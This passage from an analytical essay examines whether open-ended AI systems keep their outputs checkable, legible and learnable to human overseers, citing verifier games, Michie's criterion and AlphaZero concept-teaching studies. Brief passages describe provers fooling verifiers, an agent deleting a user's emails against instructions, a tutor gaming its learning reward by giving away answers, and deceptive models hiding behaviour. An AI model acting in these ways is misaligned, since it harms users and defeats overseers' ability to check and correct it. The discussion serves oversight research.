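This fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, because someone who can tell the 60 good answers from the 40 bad ones can safely use the system.

Kim and Lee also make soundness stricter. Their verifier must reject every possible wrong solution, whereas Kirchner and colleagues consider only wrong solutions from provers in the same family. The narrower condition is useful for deciding whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training. But an open-ended system keeps changing, and a later version may fool a verifier that no earlier version could.

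Real models don't satisfy either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and few incorrect ones. How far people can trust its approval then depends on how often the solutions it checks are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of all solutions are correct, about 95% of those it accepts will be correct. If only one in ten is correct, it will accept 90 correct solutions and 45 incorrect ones out of every 1,000, so a third of the accepted solutions will be wrong.

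Even perfect checkability guarantees only that an answer is right. The function correct(x, z) depends only on the final answer. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could ignore the prover's reasoning and compare answers, so both conditions for checkability would hold even if the prover wrote a page of nonsense followed by the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the verifier is too weak to do this, so it has to rely on the prover's steps.

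Steps that help a verifier check a result may not help a person understand it. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, can confirm a proof of a million lines. If the formal statement means what readers think it means, they can then be certain that the theorem is true without having learned why.

Some artifacts are easy to read and explain but can't yet be checked. For instance, a one-line formula might forecast a town's population in 2100 by assuming it will grow by 1% a year. Everyone can follow the calculation and see where the figure came from, but no verifier can yet determine whether the forecast is correct.

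### Michie's criterion and tests of understanding

In 1988, the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach the hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the data. A system with accurate hypotheses therefore fails the ultra-strong criterion if people can't put them to use.

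Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned the last criterion into something that experiments can measure. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S, written C(S, P), as their average accuracy in classifying new cases after studying P briefly and putting it away. Similarly, C(S, E) is the accuracy of people who have studied only a set of examples E. If M(E) is the program that a learning algorithm M produces from those examples, Michie's criterion becomes:

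C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

If people classify 60% of new cases correctly after studying the examples and 85% after studying the machine's rule, the rule passes Michie's test. If they still scored 60%, it would fail, even if the rule itself was never wrong. The hypothesis that Muggleton and colleagues tested only requires people to do at least as well with the rule as with the examples, so a rule that taught them nothing would also satisfy it. Michie's stricter wording makes a better definition.

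Studying the rule can even make people perform worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures that this happens when learning the rule requires people to search through more possibilities than their working memory can manage. Putting a rule in symbolic form therefore does not guarantee that people will understand it. Muggleton and colleagues make a similar point about formal proofs, which may be nothing like a causal or mechanistic explanation. Ordinary language does not guarantee understanding either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models did not yet suffice to teach people a strategy.

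Michie's criterion differs from learnability because it applies to one hypothesis at a time. A machine could teach people a useful rule about bridges, then one about bacteria and then one about tax law. Each might meet the criterion without making the next any easier to predict. The operators of the imaginary grid, by contrast, keep getting better at predicting the program, but it gives them no hypothesis to study.

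The criterion also tests only whether people can use a rule, which they can do without grasping the idea behind it. One of Muggleton and colleagues' sample programs defines a relation p that holds between X and Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The program calls the parent relation p1, and it records that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. Readers who work through the rules can tell that p holds between John and Harry without noticing that p means "grandparent". The researchers therefore separately measure how often people can give such a relation its everyday name.

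A fuller examination of understanding would include four tasks:

- *Use on new cases.* People apply the rule to a family they have not seen before.
- *Prediction of consequences.* They answer questions that the program doesn't address directly, such as how many biological relatives can stand in relation p to Harry. Someone who has recognised grandparents will say four.
- *Detection of errors.* They look at a version in which the line about mothers is missing, and notice that it now finds only a father's father.
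- *Explanation to another person.* They teach the idea to someone else, who then attempts the other three tasks.

The first task is the easiest to pass mechanically. Finding an error is harder to fake, because people must know what the program is supposed to do. In the last task, examiners should score the listener's performance rather than how good the explanation sounded, since a fluent speaker can repeat phrases that neither person understands. All four tasks need Michie's comparison with people who have studied only the data, because otherwise the results may reflect what people already knew.

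Passing these tests doesn't show that an idea is true. A historian of astronomy can use Ptolemy's model of the planets, predict what follows from it, find mistakes in a calculation and teach the model to students, even though it wrongly places the Earth at the centre. People who understand an artifact still need a way to check whether it is correct.

| Property | Test | Case that has the property | What the case lacks |
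|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | Do people predict later artifacts better after seeing more of them? | A grid controller whose moves its operators can foresee | A known reason for its decisions |
| Legible | Can readers with little time judge whether an output is correct? | The argument that 2 = 1 | A true conclusion |
| Checkable | Does a weaker verifier accept correct outputs and reject all incorrect ones, including deceptive ones? | An evolved sorting program that passes every necessary test | Readable code, or an explanation of why it works |
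| Explainable | Does an account of how the system reached its output match what it did? | A one-line forecast of population in 2100 | Any way to check the figure today |
| Understood | Can people do the four tasks better than those who saw only the data? | Ptolemy's model of the planets | Truth |

### Which property safety requires

Different safety tasks call for different properties. Someone deciding whether to install software written by an AI system needs checkability most. If no program can do the checking and a person has to approve the software within a few minutes, legibility matters more. Monitoring an agent depends on learnability, because overseers can recognise unusual behaviour only if they know what to expect. Investigators who want to know why a system caused an accident need an explanation that matches what it did, because a tidy justification written afterwards could mislead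 them.

Steering an open-ended system requires understanding its output, because overseers have to judge which artifacts are important, what might follow from them and whether the system should continue in the same direction. They can't make these judgments just by verifying every artifact or by predicting the next one well.

These terms are less distinct in policy documents. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026, and the consensus they published in July lists legibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. It defines legibility as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making, including its plans, tool choices and reasoning steps, in terms accessible to operators, users and others affected by its actions. A separate principle, auditability, covers whether people can reconstruct what the agent did.

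This is closer to what Kirchner and colleagues call explainability, since it concerns how an agent reached a decision, not whether a reader could spot a mistake in the result. It also depends on the account being accurate, and the same document acknowledges that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process behind its answer. The document advises developers to combine summaries of an agent's plans with records of the tools it used, and advises organisations deploying agents to choose which important decisions to flag to users as they happen. An organisation could follow all of this advice without testing whether its users understood what they saw.

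## The argument for requiring that artifacts stay learnable to people

Hughes and colleagues use their definition of open-endedness in an argument about safety. They hold that any open-ended system worth building should be able to "bring human observers along with it". The reasoning takes up only a few paragraphs of their paper, but it has several steps:

1. People can supervise and direct an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand the significance of what it produces.
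2. As artifacts grow more complex, people may lose that understanding. A system whose artifacts they can no longer learn from is neither supervised nor open-ended for them.
3. Nobody should be trying to build a powerful system in that condition.
4. Engineers can design open-ended systems that keep people learning.
5. Any open-ended system that people do build should therefore have such a design.

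If step 4 is false, the first three steps imply that people shouldn't build powerful open-ended systems at all. Hughes and colleagues seem to accept this, since they describe solving such problems as a minimum specification for any open-ended system.

The conclusion doesn't specify when people must understand the artifacts. On a weak reading, the system may run ahead of people as long as it later helps them catch up. On a strong reading, it may produce only novelty that people can learn from and understand, which is the *human-learnability requirement*. The phrase about bringing observers along fits the weak reading, although the paper's introduction also calls for guiding open-endedness towards knowledge that humanity can understand. Suppose that a system produces 20 designs a week and its overseers can master 5. After a year, the overseers have 780 designs left to master, and the system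 may have built on all of them. Supervision therefore seems to need something close to the strong reading, or at least a rule that neither people nor the system may use an artifact until somebody has understood it.

### Whether supervision needs understanding

Step 1 requires much less than full understanding. Someone who oversees a system that designs enzymes needs to know that a particular enzyme breaks down a common plastic, what else it might attack and whether the system should look for more like it, but doesn't have to follow the chemistry of each one.

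Understanding is not enough for supervision. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting the emails in a user's inbox. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but the software discarded that instruction when it condensed a long record to free up working memory. The user knew what was going wrong but could not stop the agent remotely.

A more serious objection is that understanding may not be necessary either, because overseers could judge artifacts by their effects. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work. They know which doses are safe from watching patients. Similarly, a city could adopt a machine-made bus timetable because the buses arrive on time.

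This works well when effects appear quickly and people can try the artifact on a small scale first and undo any damage, but it works badly when nobody knows which effects to look for. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative. It did make people sleep, but its maker had not looked for birth defects, and withdrew the drug in 1961 after doctors linked it to severe ones. Having some idea of how a product works helps people decide what to test. Waiting for effects also carries a risk that Hughes and colleagues mention in discussing how society should adapt. By the time decision-makers have collected information about a new artifact, it may be too entrenched to remove.

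The output of an open-ended system is even harder to judge by its effects. Each operation adds to the evidence about the same few anaesthetics, whereas an open-ended system keeps moving on to things that nobody has tried. People also can't use effects to decide what the system should work on next. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins may spend its time on obscure theorems or useless molecules. A pointless theorem has no harmful effect to observe, so only people who understand it can tell that it is pointless.

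Step 1 is therefore most convincing for steering a system, and for artifacts whose harm would be slow or irreversible. For many other artifacts, trials in a closed environment could replace much of the need for people to understand them. Sheth and colleagues recommend limiting what open-ended systems can do in the real world while methods of oversight mature.

### How long a safety judgement lasts

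Sheth and colleagues also give a formal account of how a safety judgement can go out of date. Let h(X<sub>T</sub>) be the harm that artifact T would cause, which is zero or more, and let M<sub>t</sub> be the observer's predictive model after seeing t artifacts. The estimated risk of artifact T is

R<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>T</sub>) = E[h(X<sub>T</sub>) | M<sub>t</sub>],

which is the harm the observer expects, given what they have learned so far. The artifact counts as acceptably safe at time t if this risk is no greater than some threshold ε. Safety certification fails over time if

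there are t < T < T′ such that R<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε and R<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>T′</sub>) > ε.

Suppose a system designs pesticides, harm is the number of people poisoned, and ε, the limit on estimated risk, is 0.5. After 100 designs, the overseers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that design 101 would poison 200 people and a 1 in 100 chance that design 150 would. The estimated risks are 0.2 and 2, so design 101 passes and design 150 does not. Approving design 101 gives the overseers no reason to accept design 150.

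These overseers at least know that they should stop before design 150, because both estimates rest on what they knew after design 100. The formula misses a worse failure, in which overseers who don't understand the designs might give every one the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a poisoning. Both estimates would then be 0.2 and certification would never formally fail, even if the true chance for design 150 were 1 in 100. The estimated risk depends on the observer's beliefs, so ignorance can make it low. This supports step 1 better than anything in Hughes and colleagues' text, since people can estimate an artifact's risk only as well as they understand the artifact.

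Learnability also determines whether it is worth estimating the risk again later. Overseers who have studied designs 101 to 149 can reassess design 150 just before its release, but the new estimate will be better than the old one only if they learned something relevant from those designs.

The novelty condition concerns only an observer who stops learning, so it doesn't make the requirement impossible to satisfy. Sheth and colleagues conclude from the condition that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable. It does rule out approving a whole run in advance, but people who keep learning can still approve artifacts one at a time. They may still fall behind, as in the earlier example of a steadily rising loss.

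Sheth and colleagues restate novelty in terms of probability, claiming that the observer will, on average, give some later artifact a lower probability than an earlier one. This doesn't follow in general. Suppose the observer always gives the earlier artifact a probability of one half, for an average loss of 1 bit. In nine runs out of ten, the observer is certain of the later artifact and right. In the tenth, the observer has given the artifact that appears a probability of one in a million, for a loss of about 20 bits. The average loss on the later artifact is 2 bits, so it is harder to predict, yet its average probability is about 0.9. The average probability can therefore be high despite rare but complete surprises, which matter most for safety.

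An unpredictable system is not necessarily dangerous, however, because risk depends on the harm function h, which appears in neither the novelty nor the learnability condition. For example, a program that composed ever more surprising melodies would be open-ended for its listeners and harm nobody. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when they say that a parallel formula about human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

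### What losing learnability costs people

One of the two claims in Step 2 is that a system whose artifacts people can't learn from is not open-ended for them. This follows from the definition, but a system that no longer fits a definition doesn't harm anyone for that reason alone. Hughes and colleagues argue that the claim matters because they think people need to understand open-ended systems to benefit from them, as well as to keep them safe.

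This claim is too strong for single artifacts, as anaesthetics show, but it is more plausible for a long series of them. People can cross a machine-designed bridge without understanding it, but they can't adapt the design to softer ground or see how to repair it after an earthquake. They have to go back to the machine for each new variation. Hughes and colleagues picture knowledge passing between people and machines in both directions, with each also building on its own discoveries. If people stop understanding what the machines discover, the machines may keep advancing while human knowledge gains nothing from them. Sheth and colleagues fear that people would then have less say in the direction of science and society.

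If supervision requires understanding, a system that fails the learnability test is unsupervised. But people may already be unable to supervise a system that still passes the test, as the electricity grid example showed.

### Learnable artifacts that do harm

Learnability can also make an artifact more dangerous, since a poisoner can learn from a clear, new recipe for a toxin as well as a safety inspector can. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) raises the broader objection that a system may keep producing novel and learnable artifacts without adequately addressing their value, their meaning or the capacities of the people who have to live with them.

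Neither objection refutes the argument, because Hughes and colleagues treat understanding as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and they list the danger that new knowledge will be used for harm as a separate problem. An unreadable recipe would be no safer, since a machine could still follow it and overseers could not recognise what it makes. But the toxin example shows that developers need a separate limit on harmful content. It also shows that making artifacts learnable to everyone can conflict with safety, so the requirement has to specify who should be able to learn them.

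### Which people count

Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer a free parameter of great importance. They prioritize human observers because they want artifacts that are valuable to individuals and to society, but they leave open which humans.

If every adult had to be able to learn from every artifact, most current research in mathematics and medicine would fail the test. Still, there are reasons to care about laypeople. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) warn that language models could leave laypeople furthest behind, and point out that opaque technologies have often deepened social divisions.

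Requiring that artifacts stay learnable to experts is more realistic, and sharing a toxin recipe with only a few experts is safer than publishing it. But everyone else must then trust those experts, and some of the people who know a system best may work for the company that built it. Artifacts can also become so specialised that only a handful of people in the world could learn from them.

Institutions can cover far more than any one expert by dividing the work, but even when every artifact has an expert, there may be nobody who understands how the artifacts work together. Suppose 100 specialists divide up 1,000 artifacts, so that each masters 10. Each specialist understands both members of only 45 pairs, so together they cover 4,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or about 0.9%. If two artifacts are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, probably no specialist will understand both.

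Something similar can happen between organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what happens when AI agents belonging to different organisations interact. Some failures arise only from these interactions, and no single organisation's controls can address them. The risks include agents' communication drifting beyond what people can read, and oversight becoming overloaded before anyone can intervene. The report covers agents based on language models, whether or not they are open-ended. But an open-ended system that trades designs or code with others would raise the same problem, and a company's own experts would see only their side of the exchange.

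Observers, whoever they are, may become less capable over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems weakens the mental abilities that overseers rely on. They want developers to treat the needs of overseers as equal in importance to the capability of the agents. The learnability condition assumes that seeing more artifacts makes people better at judging them. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, it could make people worse at it, particularly if an AI system does most of the judging.

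The observer could also be a machine. *TerraLingua* uses an "AI Anthropologist" to interpret a simulated society of agents without interfering in it. Its creators expect that such interpreters will have to become more powerful as the agents do. A strong enough interpreter might keep learning indefinitely, but people would then learn only from its reports, so their understanding of the artifacts would depend on whether they could trust the interpreter.

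A workable rule would probably need several kinds of observer, which is more demanding than the word "human" in the definition suggests. Independent experts could show that they understand an artifact before its release. Someone with the authority to stop the system would need to understand the artifact's consequences, and the people affected would need at least an accurate account of what it does to them.

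### Limiting each step

Developers could apply the requirement while the system is still searching for new artifacts. Sheth and colleagues propose *artifact complexity budgets*, explicit limits on how much, or how fast, complexity or novelty may increase from one artifact to the next. They also suggest keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe. They present both ideas as research directions and haven't built or tested either. They expect such constraints to involve trade-offs with speed and novelty.

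The budget could be set in lines of code, which are easy to count, but a reader may find 1,000 routine lines easier than 10 strange ones. A better budget would cap people's error in predicting or explaining the next artifact before they study it, for example at 30% of test questions wrong. This would add an upper limit on the next artifact's loss, which the definition of open-endedness lacks. Testing people at every step would be slow and expensive.

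Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody has examined. If a budget allows changes of at most 100 lines, a system can rewrite a 10,000-line program in 100 steps. Reviewers might follow each step without seeing the overall plan. Limiting the size of steps also doesn't limit how many the system takes in a day. POET already works by small changes, which Hughes and colleagues give as the reason its courses are learnable, but it produced replacements far faster than anyone could follow.

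One experiment has used a limited version of a budget based on human abilities. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a program that coaches people to race drones in a simulator. They first trained an expert AI pilot for the coach to draw on, and discouraged it from excessive speed, tilt and turning because novices couldn't follow such motion. The researchers chose these limits by hand for one sport, and the pilot stopped learning before the coaching began, so the experiment didn't test whether a budget could contain a system that keeps changing.

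### Rewarding measured learning

Another approach is to train a system on how much people learn from it, as Wang, Gu and colleagues do with their drone-flying coach. During practice, the drone carries out a blend of two commands, λ × (expert's command) + (1 − λ) × (learner's command), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The coach chooses λ from moment to moment, separately for each direction of control.

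The researchers define the coach's goal as the learner's *value of independence*, which is how well the learner would do from this point on if the coach withdrew completely. A coach rewarded for the quality of the flying could instead keep λ high and let the learner do little. Since the value of independence takes a lot of computation, the researchers train the coach on simulated learners whose skill may rise or fall after a success or a failure, and reward it when a learner's skill rises.

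They then tested the coach on 33 people, 11 for each of three coaching methods. After about 40 minutes of practice, people who trained with the new coach cut their unaided lap times by 27.9% on average. Lap times fell by 11.3% with a coach that withdrew its help on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with one that corrected the learner only as far as safety and completing the course required. The reductions in crashes and missed gates followed the same order. With such small groups, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant, although the researchers count them in favour of their coach. The results show that people can improve with a coach trained with a reward for independence, but not yet that it works better than simpler methods.

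Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, apply the same idea to language models that teach mathematics. The tutor and a student discuss a problem for up to 22 turns. The student is itself a small language model, which the researchers keep unchanged throughout. After the conversation, it tries a variant of the problem with everything the tutor wrote hidden from it, so that only its own notes can help. If p is its success rate before the lesson and q its rate afterwards, the learning gain, when there is one, is

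(q − p)/(1 − p).

A student who goes from 25% to 40% has improved by 15 of a possible 75 percentage points, a gain of 0.2. The tutor's reward is this gain, reduced if its replies or reasoning run too long. The tutor is penalized instead if it says something false or gives away the solution.

In this experiment, a reward for learning did not by itself produce teaching. Without the penalty, a small version of the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when the penalty applied. The measured gain hardly changed, at 0.23 and 0.25. The simulated student did about as well after copying an answer into its notes as after working it out, so the reward did not discourage giving answers away. The comparison used only one training run per setting, but it suggests that an open-ended system rewarded for human learning might raise test scores without improving anyone's understanding.

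The length of the lesson also had an effect. The largest tutor learned to ask students to justify their steps more often, in 22% of its teaching moves, up from 9%. It also stopped setting independent work completely, because such work helps students over many problems and each training conversation covered only one. Similarly, rewarding an AI system for how well people learn one artifact at a time could lead it to neglect what they need in order to understand later ones.

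Both experiments used simulated learners in place of people during training and covered skills that people already have, so they support step 4 only for familiar material. They don't show that the method would work for a discovery that no human teacher understands. Any such reward would also have to stay out of the system's control. Cao and Yang warn that the ability to extend its own tests of success would make a system both open-ended and hard to constrain.

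### Making teaching the system's purpose

Hughes and colleagues mention designs "whose goal is to teach human observers" as one way to meet the requirement they argue for. Kim and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a related idea called *agentic interpretability*. Most interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations. In agentic interpretability, the model itself helps people understand it over a conversation of many turns. It estimates what the user knows and misunderstands and uses this to decide what to explain next, which helps the user understand the model more accurately.

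The argument uses the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't yet manage alone but can manage with guidance. The main example is a hypothetical chess program that can converse. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It would then set puzzles that introduce a concept people have no name for, and answer the player's questions along the way.

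To test whether the player has learned the concept, one could show them new positions, ask whether the concept applies to each, and score them by the share of their answers that match the program's. Where nobody can obtain the program's answers directly, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the player's results improve. Agreement with the program shows that people have learned its concept, but they may still need to find out whether the concept is any good.

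Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on a cooperative model. A conversation may leave out exactly the behaviour that a deceptive model is hiding, so they consider other methods better suited to high-stakes safety work. Models also often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. Conversations differ from person to person, which makes experiments hard to repeat and leaves no common explanation for others to check, although a written summary at the end would help. They think now is the time to develop conversational methods, while most models are still largely cooperative.

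This weakens agentic interpretability as a form of the human-learnability requirement. It could help people keep up with a system that is trying to teach them, but the argument for the requirement is strongest when people can't assume the system is trying to do so. Kim and colleagues suggest one safeguard, also only a proposal, in which researchers question a model while altering its internal parts and check whether its explanations fit the changes.

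Some tests already measure whether language models behave like teachers. In one part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a simulated user, typically a student, asks for help with a question but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant scores well if it gives background and support and leaves the final step to the user. The test scores only the assistant's reply, so a model could do well without anyone learning anything.

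### Translating artifacts afterwards

The last option leaves the search unchanged and explains its results later. Hughes and colleagues consider using interpretability methods to work out what an open-ended system has learned, but expect this to take a formidable effort in each new field. Automated explainers might reduce the effort, but to keep up with a system whose output grows more complex without end, they would eventually have to be able to explain anything. In a narrower version, Kim and Lee have trained a *translator*, a separate model that restates a finished solution in a form that people or weaker models can check.

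Translation demands the least of the system that produces the artifacts, but it can satisfy only the weak reading of the argument unless developers add a delay. Otherwise, the system may build on an artifact long before anyone has read the translation.

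## Experiments on people learning from machine discoveries

Hughes and colleagues assume that engineers can build open-ended systems that keep people learning. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether people learn anything from what a machine has worked out. Some taught short logical rules to beginners. Others taught a chess program's plans to world champions, or looked at what professional Go players did after programs had overtaken them.

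### Teaching rules to beginners

Michie's criterion is met when people do better after studying a machine's hypothesis than after studying only the data. As King notes, Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment in which a machine met it. Their participants couldn't work out a relation between objects from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the logical rule a learning program had found. People can therefore easily use some ideas that they struggle to discover.

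In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai and colleagues tested whether teaching people machine-learned rules could harm their learning as well as help it. They used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A program learned the winning strategy as logical rules, which the researchers turned into words and pictures by hand. Participants who received rules that fitted a "cognitive window" did significantly better than people who learned alone, while those who received rules outside the window did significantly worse.

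A rule falls outside the window if it overloads working memory, or if applying it takes more effort than working out the answer directly. Someone who can see that the opponent has two noughts in a row gains nothing from a rule that finds the same move by listing every line on the board. According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), Michie had already written of a "human window" set by the brain's limits on computation and storage.

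The order of lessons matters too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, people studied how to merge two sorted lists before they tried to sort a whole one. This helped them rediscover merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. The earlier artifact made the later one easier to learn, as the learnability condition requires.

Writing explanations by hand, or from hand-made templates, would be too slow for a system that produces hundreds of artifacts. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* therefore tested explanations that language models wrote from learned programs. Other language models rated these above the hand-made templates, and a check with human raters supported the ratings. But in a trial across three related subjects, the explanations did not significantly improve people's performance. The researchers suspect that thorough answers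 overwhelm people on simple problems. The trial can't exclude a small benefit, but it shows that good ratings are weak evidence that an explanation helps people learn.

All these experiments used rules that people already knew, such as how to sort a list. They show that beginners can learn from a machine's rule, but not that people can learn something no person knew before.

### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

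AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, whose layers turn a chess position into lists of numbers, with a search that tries out continuations and picks the one it rates best. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in a layer's list, z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the position shows the concept.

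To find a concept, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a weaker line that it considered and rejected. If z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the numbers after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, they solve:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v<sub>d</sub>|, such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t.

The concept must be at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the total weight leaves most weights at zero, so the concept depends on few features. A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so the method also needs a positive margin. Suppose a layer has three numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 1, 0) for the rejected line, and the margin is 1. The solution with the smallest total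 weight is v = (0, 0.25, 0), because 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1. It puts all the weight on the number that differs most between the two lines.

This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. The researchers add constraints from several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, which reduces noise and makes it less likely that one list of weights mixes several ideas.

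The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. They also chose layers of the network in which AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for grandmasters.

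### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting concepts were already known to people or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions showing the concept. They trained the student to match the final version's choices on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, a student reached a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations through self-play.

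The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the patterns in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

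Many of the rejected candidates were never useful ideas, so the 97.6% rejection rate doesn't show that people could never learn that share of what AlphaZero knows. People may still be unable to learn a concept that passes the filters, because the student is an earlier version of the same network and, unlike a person, already represents chess much as its teacher does. The novelty test also compares games rather than knowledge, so it may count an idea as new if grandmasters know it but rarely play it.

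### The test with four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all held a world championship title and ranked in the top 0.004% of rated players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, which the researchers never named or described. The players first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They worked at home and had two hours for the first stage, one for the second and two for the third, or about 7 to 10 minutes for each test puzzle and 4 or 5 minutes for each solution.

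| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The journal article reports a 6% gain for the fourth player, which would be one extra puzzle out of 16, but the last test had only 15 puzzles. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

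One concept involved provoking a weakness in the opponent's position and exploiting it much later. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the cover of Black's king, so White could then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The researchers could not say exactly what the concept's example positions had in common.

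An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, but a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This is a good test of whether the players could apply an idea to new cases, but it does not test whether they could explain the idea, spot a misuse of it or win more games.

The lack of a control group limits the result more than the small number of players does. The players may have improved simply because studying AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely with such experienced players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. They had included a control in their experiments with networks, training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Giving other grandmasters an hour with such positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

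The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported figures suggest. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, about a seventh of the gain. But the results behind that average were eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and these can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 times its standard error. If studying made no difference and each player was equally likely to go up or down, all four would go up one time in 16. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions need a larger one.

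Other evidence is mixed on how common learnable ideas are inside such networks. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. It detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. If the deeper layers contribute most to the network's strength, its best ideas may be far from the ones people use, but people might still be able to learn them.

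### Go after AlphaGo

Records of professional Go games provide far more data than chess experiments on four people, although nobody assigned the players to study with or without programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo preferred. The quality of a move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the score is 97.

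The quality of professionals' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs followed. A game's novel move was the first one that led to a sequence missing from all earlier records. Before the programs, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by a further 0.52, which shrank the gap to about 0.09 points. Professionals also left known sequences earlier in the game, with almost no loss in quality.

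They might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues ran several checks:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have left all recorded sequences. These had improved as well.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Those replies were also better than before.
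- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before the programs appeared. Human novelty still rose by about as much.

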